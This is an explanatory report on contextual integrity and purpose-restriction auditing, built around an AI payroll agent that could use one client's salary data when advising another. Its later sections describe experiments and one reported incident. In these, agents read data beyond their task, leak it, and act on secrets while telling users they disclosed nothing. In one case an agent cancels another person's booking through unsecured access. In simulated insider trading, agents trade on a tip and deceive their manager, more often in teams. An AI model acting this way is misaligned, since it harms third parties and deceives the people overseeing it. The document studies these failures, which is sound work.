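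Nissenbaum assumes that social life divides into contexts, such as health care, education and commerce. Each context has its own roles, activities and aims, and its norms come from law, custom, ethics, practical necessity and even fashion. Malkin argues that nobody can derive a norm from first principles, because a norm needs some consensus behind it. The reliable method is to find out what people in the context expect. For a payroll bureau, contracts and regulators' guidance record much of what people expect. The rest is custom, such as not discussing one client with another.

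To judge a new practice, an analyst lists its five parameters and compares them with those of the flow that existing norms govern. A mismatch is only a provisional violation, because treating every mismatch as final would rule out useful innovations. The analyst presumes that the established norm is right, then compares how the old and new practices affect the interests of the people involved, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting.

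Suppose the bureau proposes that its agent consult every client's payroll whenever it advises any of them. The clients' interests may roughly cancel out, since each would see the others' pay. One objection is that the proposal is unfair to the engineer, who would be negotiating with an employer that knows the engineer's present salary and reveals nothing comparable in return. A stronger objection is that it could undermine the bureau's purpose, which is to do its clients' payroll work. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their records will go may lie to doctors or avoid them, endangering themselves and others. Employers who expect a bureau to use their payroll for competitors have a similar reason to withhold data or take the work back in-house.

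Contextual integrity favours established norms, and Nissenbaum acknowledges that critics may object that practices often survive because they suit the powerful. Pay secrecy is open to this criticism because it makes underpayment harder for employees to notice. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) calls a norm legitimate only insofar as it supports the ends and values of its context. An argument for publishing everyone's pay bands could therefore succeed under the theory, but that argument would not justify giving one employer private access to another's payroll.

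### The theory in logical form

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses part of the theory in temporal logic, which can represent the order of events. Order matters because a norm may depend on an earlier consent or require a later notice. The logic covers only the descriptive half of the theory. It can determine whether a flow obeys a given set of norms, but people still have to decide whether the norms are good.

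A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital disclose patient information for treatment. A negative norm forbids a transmission unless some condition holds. For example, HIPAA forbids most disclosures of psychotherapy notes unless the patient authorises them. A transmission is acceptable if it satisfies at least one applicable positive norm and every applicable negative norm.

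Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe a later version of the logic that covers the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule and includes a term for purpose. In one of their examples, a hospital may send health information only to the patient's doctor for treatment, or with the patient's earlier consent. Adapted to what a payroll bureau may pass on, that example becomes:

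```
∀ p₁, p₂, m, q, t, τ.
   send(p₁, p₂, m, τ) ∧ inrole(p₁, bureau, τ)
     ∧ tagged(m, q, t) ∧ attr_in(t, pay)
   →
   ( inrole(p₂, employerOf(q), τ) ∧ purp(m, payroll) )
   ∨
   ∃ e, τ′. ( τ′ < τ ∧ inrole(e, employerOf(q), τ′)
              ∧ authorises(e, sendaction(p₁, p₂, (q, t)), τ′) )
```

When a bureau p₁ sends any recipient p₂ a message m at time τ, and m is tagged as information t about the pay of an employee q, either p₂ must be q's employer and the purpose of the message must be payroll, or q's employer e must have authorised the transmission at some earlier time τ′.

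If the agent tells A that B pays the engineer 61,000, the disclosure violates the norm whatever its purpose, because A is not the engineer's employer and B has not authorised it. Software cannot evaluate the purpose term, `purp`, so Datta and colleagues leave it to a human expert. Their logic treats each statement as true, false or unknown. If the agent sends the same payroll line to B without separate authorisation, the recipient meets the norm but the purpose is unknown, so the result is unknown until a person decides.

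The `tagged` term is also limited because the logic assumes that the sender labels each message with the kinds of information it carries. "B pays 61,000" should be tagged as the engineer's pay, but "Offer 62,000" would naturally be tagged as A's proposed offer, in which case this norm does not apply to it.

### Data about a business

Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, and one of its five parameters is the person the information is about. Brown's equipment-failure records are not about any person, and neither is B's pay structure once the bureau removes the names.

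*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) presents a document filter built on contextual integrity. The filter releases a personal record only if the reader has a link to its subject. Internal documents about the organisation have no individual subject, so the reader needs only a permitted role. That rule is reasonable inside a single clinic, but at a bureau with competing clients it could let an agent with a payroll role read every client's pay grades.

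The obvious repair is to name the client as the subject. B's pay structure is about B, and the other four parameters need no change. Suitable norms already exist, since contractors have long been expected to keep clients' business confidential. Justifying those norms is harder, because a firm has no autonomy or dignity of the kind that supports an individual's privacy. The argument has to rest on commercial interests and on the purpose of the setting, because firms will not hand work to outsiders they cannot trust. A firm's claim to secrecy can also be weaker than a person's, for instance when the secret is that it underpays its staff. The repaired test gives sensible results for B's data, but it extends Nissenbaum's theory to firms, which most of her arguments were not about.

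### Norms for AI contractors are unsettled

The test compares an information flow with a norm, so it needs an existing norm. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance for AI agents, which can work across many contexts at once and help shape the settings they work in. The paper reports continuing disagreement over whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that the appropriateness of a flow may be indeterminate where no norm exists.

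There are two replies. The first is that much of the contractor's position is familiar. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that when people act in long-established roles, such as lawyer or teacher, the obligations of those roles can carry over into the norms for a flow. A payroll bureau that replaces its clerks with an agent is still a payroll bureau, and its clients can expect the same confidentiality as before. The second reply comes from Nissenbaum, who once described the test as comparing a new practice with an old one but came to think that the old one is not needed. An analyst can map the new flow and judge it directly by interests, values and the purposes of the setting.

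These replies settle the case of the agent that gives A the engineer's salary, but they are less helpful with training. A clerk who has run hundreds of payrolls knows roughly what engineers earn, and most clients would not object if that experience improved the clerk's advice. A model trained on the same payrolls may retain far more detail and serve every client at once. People have not agreed whether the norm for the clerk's experience covers the model, and the three comparisons can organise that argument without deciding it. A contractor in this position would do better to ask its clients than to guess. Malkin recalls that companies behind voice assistants thought they were free to have contractors listen to users' recordings, and had to apologise and backtrack when users found out.

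### Influence without a second flow

Contextual integrity has most trouble with influence. B sends its payroll to the bureau, which is a proper flow. The agent later recommends that A offer 62,000, which also looks like a proper flow, from an adviser to a client. The breach happens inside the agent, when it uses B's payroll to form its advice to A, and no information passes between parties at that step. Benchmarks built on the theory can have the same gap. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) scores only an agent's outward actions, so that it does not penalise reasoning that never reaches a recipient.

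Nissenbaum's account of inference covers part of the problem. When a shop works out from purchases that a customer is pregnant, the norms for pregnancy apply to that fact, not the looser norms for shopping data. Similarly, if A can calculate B's figure from a two-firm average, A has received B's figure and the flow fails the test. But A could receive the advice "Offer 62,000" without learning anything about B. Nissenbaum also observes that machine learning can support different treatment of people without deriving any nameable fact about them, but leaves that problem outside the article's scope.

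A better reply is to distinguish the roles that one company plays. Malkin considers a company that collects speech through a smart speaker to answer questions and then uses it for advertising. The company has taken on a second role, as an advertiser, outside the context in which users shared their speech. Thornton and colleagues similarly treat one person acting in two capacities as two parties. On this view, the bureau as B's payroll contractor and the bureau as A's adviser are different recipients. When the agent opens B's file to answer A, B's data passes from the contractor to the adviser, and that flow fails the contextual integrity test even if A never sees the figure.

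This works well for acquisition, where the agent identifiably reads the data during A's task, but badly when B's figure is already in the agent's context window or the model's weights. If everything the agent holds counted as passing to its new role when it starts work for A, starting the task would be a breach even if the agent ignored B's figure. Under the same rule, a clerk who handles both payrolls would do wrong by picking up the phone to A. The objection to influence is that B's data changed the answer, which a rule about who holds the data cannot address.

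The remaining option is to add a parameter for use. Datta had urged this on Nissenbaum because US privacy rules so often refer to use, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded". Her reason was that a company takeover can give data to a firm that could not properly have received it directly. The logic that Datta and colleagues describe already covers acts of use as well as sending, so a norm could forbid the bureau to use an employee's pay for anything except payroll. But software can check such a norm only against a record of what the agent used. Someone must first define what counts as using a figure for a purpose, so that it is clear whether an agent that read a pay figure for B on Monday used it when it recommended 62,000 to A on Tuesday.

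## Defining when information is used for a purpose

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, propose that an act is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. They express this definition mathematically so that software could check a log of someone's actions against a rule such as "use patient records only for treatment".

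The main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays by a new method. The physician X-rays a patient and sends the record to the practice. Hospital policy allows this only for treatment, but the referral also earns the physician money. Sending the record added nothing to the diagnosis if the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, but otherwise it was a sensible step towards treatment, even if the practice's test then failed.

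A simpler definition would count an act as being for a purpose only if it actually furthered that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues compared the two definitions in a survey with 187 usable responses. Respondents read about a case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the specialist failed, 95% judged that the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker planned only to cut the hospital's costs but the specialist succeeded, 71% judged that the worker had broken it. The scenarios explicitly mentioned plans, which may have led respondents to focus on them.

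### Planning as a calculation

Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process to work out which acts belong to a plan. This is a standard model of making a series of choices under uncertainty, with a set of states (the situations the planner can be in) and a set of actions. For each action in each state, the model gives the probability of each possible next state and a reward that measures how well the action serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

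A strategy σ picks one action for every state. Its value from state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what comes next:

```
V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, σ(s)) · V(σ, s′)
                           s′
```

A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value from any state.

In the physician's case, the X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician has to send it to the practice, whose test works with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12. If γ is 0.9, for example, a diagnosis made straight after a clear X-ray is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so no optimal plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray.

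Discounting doesn't rule out every pointless act. After the diagnosis there is no reward left to delay, so a strategy that then sends the record is still optimal, although nobody would call the sending treatment. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which ends the process with no further reward. They discard an optimal strategy if another optimal strategy never does more and sometimes stops sooner. An act is for the purpose if it belongs to one of the remaining strategies. Without this step, if an agent finished its task and then browsed B's files, the browsing would count as being for the task's purpose.

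An act can be for a purpose without being strictly necessary to achieve it. If a physician could reach a diagnosis by either consulting a specialist or ordering an MRI scan, neither is strictly necessary, but whichever the physician chooses is for diagnosis.

### The audit algorithm

The audit algorithm takes a model of the environment, with rewards for a single purpose, and a log of states and actions. It calculates the best achievable value in each state, then searches the log for three faults: a step that the model does not allow, an action worth less than the best one available, and an action other than Stop that is worth nothing. Any of these faults means that nobody planning perfectly for that purpose alone would have acted this way. If the purpose is treatment, a fault therefore violates a rule that records are *only for* treatment. To check a rule that records are *not for* profit,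 the auditor runs the algorithm with profit as the reward, and a fault shows that the physician complied.

If the algorithm finds no fault, the audit is inconclusive. Suppose the X-ray is unclear and the physician sends it to the practice. That is the best plan for treatment, but it is also the best plan for profit if only referrals earn the physician money. The log is the same whichever purpose the physician had, so the physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed a rule to use information only for a given purpose, though a physician who passes the audit is at least doing what treatment requires.

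The algorithm can also produce false accusations, because it compares people's behavior with perfect planning. An honest physician who planned poorly would fail the audit, and so would an AI agent that made a useless search.

### B's record in A's task

The same method works for the payroll bureau. Suppose A's pay bands allow an offer of either 58,000 or 62,000, and the engineer will accept any offer above present pay. Before it opens B's file, the agent considers it equally likely that B pays 57,000 or 61,000. A hire at 58,000 is worth 10 to A, a hire at 62,000 is worth 4, and a rejected offer is worth nothing. The expected rewards are then:

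| What the agent knows | Offer 58,000 | Offer 62,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from B's file | 5 | 4 |
| B pays 57,000 | 10 | 4 |
| B pays 61,000 | 0 | 4 |

Without B's file, the agent's best choice is to offer 58,000, which succeeds half the time. If it reads the file first, it can always make the lowest offer that the engineer will accept. With γ at 0.9, reading first is worth 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 4) = 6.3, compared with 5 for offering immediately. Reading first also raises A's chance of hiring the engineer from 50% to 100%.

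B's record in fact shows 61,000, so the log shows that the agent read the file and offered 62,000. If the auditor sets the purpose as "hire the engineer for A", both steps are optimal and the algorithm reports no violation. But B supplied the record "only for running B's payroll". If the auditor tests the reading against that purpose, when no payroll is due, the reading has no value and the algorithm reports a violation.

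The auditor therefore has to know the purpose attached to the record, which means the restriction must stay attached to the data wherever it goes. A check based only on the task would let the agent read B's file because it is useful for answering A's question. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task-based check that turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate limiting which tools the agent may use. The paper acknowledges that such a certificate does not prove that later uses of the returned data respect a privacy purpose.

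Checking the purpose of a reading might not be enough if B's payday fell in the same session. The agent would have a proper reason to read B's figure, but the figure would still be in the context window during A's task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this as a general limit of access control, which determines whether an agent may have information but not how the agent uses it.

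An earlier version of Tschantz and colleagues' work, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), leaves open how to treat actions with mixed purposes. In its example, a traveller from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. The traveller would drive if attending only one event, but can attend both only by flying. Neither flight would happen without both purposes, so the paper's definition counts each flight as being for both. Yet it would be strange for the lecture's host to pay for the flight to New York. The paper concludes that, because people can deny their motives, banning conflicts of interest and separating duties is justified even if it reduces efficiency. An agent that runs B's payroll and sets the pay in A's job offers in the same session has such a conflict of interest.

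### Whether the information entered the planning

Even when the agent had a good reason to open the record, it may still have used the record for something else. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing) addresses this with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner doesn't know which state it is in. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation.

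One example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, although its database may return gender as part of a larger record. One advertisement earns 9 from women and 3 from men, another earns 3 from women and 9 from men, and a compromise advertisement earns 7 from either. If the network uses gender, it shows each visitor the better-matched advertisement and earns 9. If it ignores gender and expects equal numbers of men and women, either targeted advertisement earns 6 on average, so it should show the compromise.

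Tschantz and colleagues model ignoring information by merging all observations that differ only in the forbidden detail. The planner then updates its beliefs as if it knew only that it had made one of the merged observations. They call this simulated ignorance. The auditor must decide which observations to merge. For example, a ban on using gender might or might not also forbid using the fact that the database has no entry for gender.

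In the bureau's case, the auditor would merge "B pays 57,000" with "B pays 61,000". The agent would then have to plan from the first row of the table, where the best offer is 58,000, so an offer of 62,000 would be a fault. But this result depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If public salary data had given the agent good reason to put the chance that B pays 61,000 above 60%, 62,000 would have been the better offer even without B's file.

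The paper gives two definitions of obeying such a rule. Under the "cognitive" definition, the agent must have chosen its actions by planning with the merged observations. The "behaviorist" definition requires only that its actions match such a plan, and an outside auditor can test only for this match. Suppose B's record had shown 57,000 and the agent had used it to choose an offer of 58,000. The agent would have broken the rule under the cognitive definition, but an auditor would find no violation because an agent without that information would have made the same offer.

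The test has another gap when two plans are equally good. If A doesn't care whether the engineer starts on a Monday or a Tuesday, the agent could propose Monday whenever B's record shows 61,000 and still pass. Tschantz and colleagues argue that this is not use for the restricted purpose, because it does nothing to improve A's hiring. B would still have reason to object, since anyone at A who knew the code could learn B's figure from the start date. One remedy they suggest is to make the agent commit to a plan before it can see the protected information.

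### Influence as a causal effect

Both gaps disappear if the test is whether B's data can change what A receives. Let Y be the agent's output to A, X everything the agent may properly use, such as A's request and pay bands, and Z the out-of-scope data. Z has no influence if

```
P(Y | do(X = x, Z = z)) = P(Y | do(X = x, Z = z′))    for all x, z and z′
```

"Do" means that a tester sets these values instead of waiting for them to occur. The definition compares probability distributions because a language model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. It keeps X fixed because A's and B's salaries both follow the market, so A's offers would tend to rise with B's payroll even if the agent had never seen it.

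Suppose the agent offers 62,000 in 70% of runs when B's record shows 61,000 and in 40% of runs when it shows 57,000, and offers 58,000 in all other runs. B's record has influenced the output, even though many individual runs would have produced the same offer with either figure. Statistical distance, a common measure of the size of this effect, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is ½ × (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3. The statutes set no threshold for "use", and one cannot be derived from this calculation.

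Computer scientists know this condition as noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced for systems that hold secrets and serve untrusted users. A system satisfies it if nothing an untrusted user sees depends on the secret inputs. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) that interference is equivalent to a causal effect. The secret inputs interfere exactly when changing them, with the other inputs fixed, can change the distribution of what the untrusted user sees. An auditor can therefore test for interference with methods from drug trials. Noninterference also follows from the cognitive definition, because an agent that really plans under simulated ignorance treats all the merged observations alike.

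Tschantz and colleagues also proved that someone who can only send inputs to a running system and watch its outputs can never be certain that interference occurred, because a system that ignores those inputs could have produced the same outputs. The tester has to assign inputs at random, repeat the experiment many times and settle for a statistical conclusion. B is in this position, but the bureau can restart its own agent from the same point with a different record.

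Engineers can instead try to guarantee noninterference through the software around the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. Anything the model writes takes the label of the conversation it came from. The paper's computer-checked proof shows that a result can depend only on inputs whose labels allow it, except that secret data may affect whether the program finishes. An agent that halted whenever B paid more than 60,000 would therefore reveal one fact about B's payroll.

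This guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the model's plan, but it is imprecise. Once B's record is in the conversation, every offer the model writes there carries B's label, even if the record did not affect it. A rule against sending B's data to A would keep all of these offers from A. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes more precise tracking of labels through a language model as an open problem.

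### Use through a proxy

A test of influence can miss B's data if the agent has the same information in another form. Suppose B pays 5% of salary into a pension, and the agent can see that the engineer's contribution is 3,050. It can then work out that the salary is 61,000 without opening the payroll file. A tester who changed only the payroll line would see no effect on the offer, so Z has to include everything derived from B's data, such as old notes and summaries.

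*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of indirect use "proxy use". A program has proxy use of protected information if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with that information and also affects the output. The paper's main example is again a shop that infers pregnancy from purchases, as Target did to market baby products.

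They measure the association between an intermediate result X and the protected information Z as

```
d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)
```

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 1 if each determines the other, as salary and a 5% pension contribution do, and 0 if they are independent. The association has to run in both directions because a customer's whole shopping history might predict pregnancy, yet pregnancy does not predict the whole history. Otherwise, almost any program that used shopping data would count as using pregnancy. To measure the effect on the output, they replace the intermediate result with one from a randomly chosen person and find the probability that the output changes. The auditor sets a minimum for each measure.

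Datta and colleagues examine the program's internals because its outputs may not reveal a proxy. They imagine a retailer that markets baby products to pregnant customers. It also markets them to non-pregnant customers who never look at advertisements, in large enough numbers that the advertising has no correlation with pregnancy across all customers. The program still predicts pregnancy and acts on it. They also prove that no definition based purely on inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once, including that replacing protected information with a perfect predictor of it should still count as use.

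The method leaves people to decide whether a particular proxy use is wrong. For example, income may be a proxy for health, but a lender has good reason to consider it. The method worked on decision trees, linear models and random forests, whose calculations an auditor can divide into readable parts. A language model has no comparable list of parts to check.

### What an auditor needs

None of these definitions lets an auditor simply read the agent's plan. They require different things instead:

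| Test | What the auditor needs | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for a purpose | A full log, and a model of the agent's options and their value for that purpose | The actions could have been for that purpose |
| Simulated ignorance | The same, plus the agent's starting beliefs and a list of observations to merge | An agent ignoring the data could have acted the same way |
| No influence | Repeated runs in which only the out-of-scope data changes | Any effect was too small for the test to detect |
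| No proxy use | The program's internal steps and representative data | No step that the method can examine exceeded both minimums |

Language models often explain their plans, but those explanations don't prove which information the models used. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports 108 passages in which an agent gave reasons for refusing to treat doubtful customer records as eligible for marketing. The paper treats these passages as evidence of how the agent behaved, not how it reasoned, and bases its conclusions on the agent's logged actions. Similarly, a written plan that never mentions B doesn't prove that B's figure had no effect, but the auditor can still check whether the plan is consistent with the log.

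The influence test is the most practical for a language model, because the bureau can run it without modelling the agent's options or understanding its internal steps. But it can't replace the purpose rule. An agent that opened B's file for A's task and then ignored it would pass, and the test would flag the agreed salary survey even though the survey is meant to influence A's offers.

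## How agents treat data they were not meant to use

In experiments published in 2026, AI agents often read data their task did not need, passed it to people who should not have received it, and acted on it without admitting it. Most of these experiments involved no attacker, and the only safeguard, if any, was a written instruction. The people and records were fictional, and researchers often designed the tasks to tempt the agent. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often a real payroll bureau's agent would misuse client data.

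### Reading more than the task needs

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 routine tasks in fields such as health care, finance and human resources. The agents could complete every task without accessing out-of-scope data. One task required two of a patient's laboratory results. The agent could request only those two fields or the whole record, which also included the patient's home address and national identity number. In other tasks, the agent could open an unrelated staff list, or a file with a warning in its name not to read it. The researchers counted a breach whenever a tool returned out-of-scope data to the agent, whatever the agent did with it afterwards.

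All ten agents committed breaches. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so in 7% of tasks, GPT-5.1 in 21%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. Agents that completed more tasks generally read more out-of-scope data, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). But GPT-5.1 completed about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4, roughly 86%, with less than half as many breaches, so an agent can do the work well without reading as much out-of-scope data.

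Under this test, an item is in scope only if the agent would fail the task without it, so data that only helps confirm an answer is out of scope. The test is closer to data minimisation, the GDPR's rule against processing more data than a purpose requires, than to purpose limitation. A nurse who opens a patient's whole record to find two results has read too much, but still for the patient's treatment. An agent that opens client B's payroll to advise client A breaks both rules. The benchmark shows that agents read more than they need, but it doesn't show how often they would open one client's files while working for another.

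Confidentiality warnings did not reliably keep agents from revealing sensitive data. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the agent's tools and asked a question designed to draw out sensitive data. Some cases carried a marker such as "CONFIDENTIAL" with an explicit prohibition. Five of the ten agents revealed sensitive data at least three percentage points more often in marked cases than in unmarked ones, and three did so at least three points less often. Two of those three were small Llama models that simply refused more questions. The third, GPT-5.1, mentioned the marker in its reasoning but read the data anyway.

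These figures measure what agents revealed afterwards, not whether they opened the data. They also compare marked cases with different, unmarked ones, so some of the gap may come from differences between the cases. Still, the bureau has little reason to expect that marking B's payroll "confidential" would keep an agent out. A general privacy instruction in the prompt worked somewhat better, reducing out-of-scope reading by 4 to 13 percentage points across the five agents tested. But each agent still read out-of-scope data more than half as often as without it.

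An agent has more reason to search data it was not meant to use when it lacks information a task requires. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents filling in web forms for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical appointments. The user supplied a summary that lacked one required item, which the agent could find only in more sensitive records that the user had not authorised it to use. Across six models and three agent frameworks, unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. Some of this came from wording on the forms that encouraged extra detail, but supplying the missing item cut disclosure by more than half.

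The effect of missing information varied by task. In the medical task, GPT-5.4 opened 17% of the sensitive sources when the summary was complete and 58% when it was incomplete. In the travel task, several models opened more of the sensitive sources when nothing was missing. In the job application task, three models left the sensitive files alone but invented an email address for the applicant in every run.

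The payroll agent faces a similar gap when A asks what to offer the engineer, because A's files do not show what the engineer earns now. Looking in B's payroll would breach B's confidence, and inventing a figure would mislead A. The agent should tell A that the figure is unavailable and work from A's pay bands.

Agents outside the laboratory have also used access they happened to find. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) recounts a widely reported case from August 2026 in which a user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation through an unsecured software interface. The user had not asked for this, and the agent could not reverse it. We can't infer from one incident how often this happens, but it shows that an agent may treat missing access controls as permission. A document store that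 fails to separate B's files from A's would present the same opportunity.

### Passing data to the wrong people

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) tested nine models on 125 office scenarios, such as reporting to a manager or writing to an outside partner. Each agent typically retrieved four items the recipient needed and four sensitive items the recipient should not see. DeepSeek-R1 passed on at least one sensitive item in 16% of scenarios, and Grok-3 did so in 51%.

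DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, partly because its answers contained the least information. It passed on only 53% of the items the recipient needed, while GPT-5 passed on 93% and leaked in 28% of scenarios. More complete answers tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. Using larger models or more reasoning did not solve the problem.

The agents generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, which suggests that they recognise a company's boundary to some extent. This might protect B if the agent sees A as an outsider. But A is also the client the agent is trying to help, and these scenarios did not include an outsider who was also the agent's client.

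More recent models still leak information. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks that use applications such as email, calendars and Slack. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check and included details from it that the manager did not need to see.

Across twelve combinations of model and framework, leakage ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every combination completed at least 93% of the tasks, so differences in ability don't explain the range. The framework also mattered. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 37% of tasks in one framework and 45% in another.

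These percentages overstate how often agents leak data in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, worded the requests to create opportunities for oversharing, and did not give the agents the privacy rules. The results are more useful for comparing agents and for showing that a single run without a leak proves little. When each task was run five times, the share on which Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once rose to 46%. A contractor that repeats the same job for hundreds of clients would give its agent many more chances to leak.

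Telling a model to restrict its use of certain data helps, but not reliably. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a customer's age, gender, income and occupation, then asked them to prepare a tool call (a request to other software) for a product offer. Most of the prompts also contained a note pressing the model to include the customer's details. In 90 sessions, the prompt told the model to limit or avoid using these details, but 40 of the resulting calls contained at least one prohibited detail.

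The strictest instruction tied permission to the declared purpose and destination, and included a clause overriding any note to the contrary. Even so, 8 of 30 calls broke the rule, all from the three Claude models; the two DeepSeek models complied every time. The experiment used a single task and ran each combination of instruction, pressure and model once, so it cannot rank the developers. It shows a leak that a client could easily miss, because many applications show the user the agent's final reply but not the contents of its tool calls.

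### What stronger secrecy instructions change

Taraz and colleagues studied what happens when someone presses an agent to explain a decision whose real reason is confidential. In their simulated company, four employees each have a personal agent, and the agents must divide the work. Two employees privately refuse to work with a colleague who has harassed them, but one of the two has to. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for reasons.

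The researchers ran 140 agents, using seven models with downloadable weights, at each of three levels of instruction. When the instructions did not mention confidentiality, 71% of the agents disclosed that their employee wanted to avoid the colleague. A general confidentiality instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific instruction reduced it to 1%. Instructions worked better here than in any of the other experiments.

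However, the agents became less honest. The share that avoided both false claims and misleading explanations fell from 38% with no confidentiality instruction to about 20% in either of the other two conditions. Typically, an agent claimed that its employee was well suited to the other task, or gave a true but minor consideration as the real reason. In a related test with 100 agents, adding an instruction never to lie did not reduce false claims.

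The confidentiality instruction also did not stop agents from acting on the secret. Under the general instruction, 135 of the 140 agents still tried to keep their employee away from the colleague. They were entitled to try, since the preference belonged to the person they represented. The payroll agent would have no such right to use B's figure. If the bureau told it only to keep B's payroll secret, it might still use the figure to recommend 62,000 to A and, when A asked why, give a plausible but false explanation based on A's pay bands.

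These rates come from a single scenario designed to make honesty, secrecy and getting the work done conflict. Unlike most of the agents in that scenario, a payroll agent can avoid the conflict honestly, by calculating the offer without B's data and truthfully explaining the calculation.

### Acting on data the agent promised to keep private

The clearest evidence of influence comes from *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), in which agents completed a task on one website and then another on a second. On the first site, the agent learned something private about its user, such as membership of a trade union. On the second, it might then have to register the user for an event, either through one of several organisations, including that union, or without naming any organisation. Every option completed the task. The user had told the agent not to reveal other accounts or personal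 details to any website.

Across six models, agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61% of 7,630 sessions. When they had learned something else, they chose that particular organisation or other specific option in only 1.2% of sessions. The researchers changed the secret from session to session and shuffled the options, so a preference for one option or position cannot explain the result. Agents that went directly to the second site, without learning any secret, chose the neutral option 87% of the time. Because only the private fact changed and the agents' choices changed with it, the result comes close to meeting the causal definition of influence.

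An agent's stated intention to keep the secret did little to prevent leaks. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes, before reaching the second site, that it would not share what it had learned, but its choice revealed the secret in 57% of those sessions. In about a third of all the sessions that leaked, the agent's final message told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, opened a help guide specific to the user's subscription plan. It then explained that it "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open". The agent considered it forbidden to reveal the information but not to use it. A payroll agent that reasoned this way about B's record would commit the influence breach while believing it had kept B's confidence.

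The agents can be defended on the grounds that the secret belonged to the user they were serving, the matching option could look more helpful, and the instruction prohibited disclosure but did not mention use. An agent might be more careful with a competitor's data under a rule that explicitly forbade relying on it. In all but one of 840 sessions where agents chose the neutral option after recording the secret in their notes, the agents cited the privacy instruction in their reasoning. This suggests they could follow the instruction when they realised a choice would reveal something.

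Agents were, however, much more likely to reveal a secret if they had needed it for the first task. When the first task required the secret, learning it raised the rate at which they chose the matching option by 71 percentage points, compared with 32 points when the task did not require it. Running B's payroll requires the engineer's salary, so the bureau's situation resembles the riskier case. The experiment kept everything from the first task in the context window, so it does not show what would happen if the software cleared the window between clients.

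Dong and colleagues found no hidden influence in a paired-run test, where only the out-of-scope data changes between runs. Two DeepSeek models were told not to use income when preparing product offers for customers who differed only in income ($75,000, $175,000 or $275,000). The models chose the "standard" product tier in all 60 calls. When the rules allowed income to determine the tier, they chose the correct tier in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected at least a strong effect.

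That result is encouraging but narrow. A model told to ignore income has an obvious default in "standard", like the stock jokes in Holtzman and West's experiment, but a job offer has no such default.

### Trading on inside information

Like a trader with a confidential tip, the payroll agent has valuable information that it must not use. In a 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about a coming merger, traded on it, and then hid the real reason from its manager.

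In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Public advice was to hold the shares, but a private tip made buying them profitable. No prompt told the agents to use or conceal the tip. Agents acting alone traded on it in 35% of runs.

Teams of three agents traded on the tip in 68% of runs. One agent gathered information, another formed a recommendation, and a third made the trade and reported to management. When the manager asked directly about the trade, the agents usually kept up the deception, in 31% of all single-agent runs and 62% of all team runs, or about nine in ten of the runs in which they had traded on the tip. This is a concern for contractors that divide jobs among sub-agents, because the additional agents did not act as a check.

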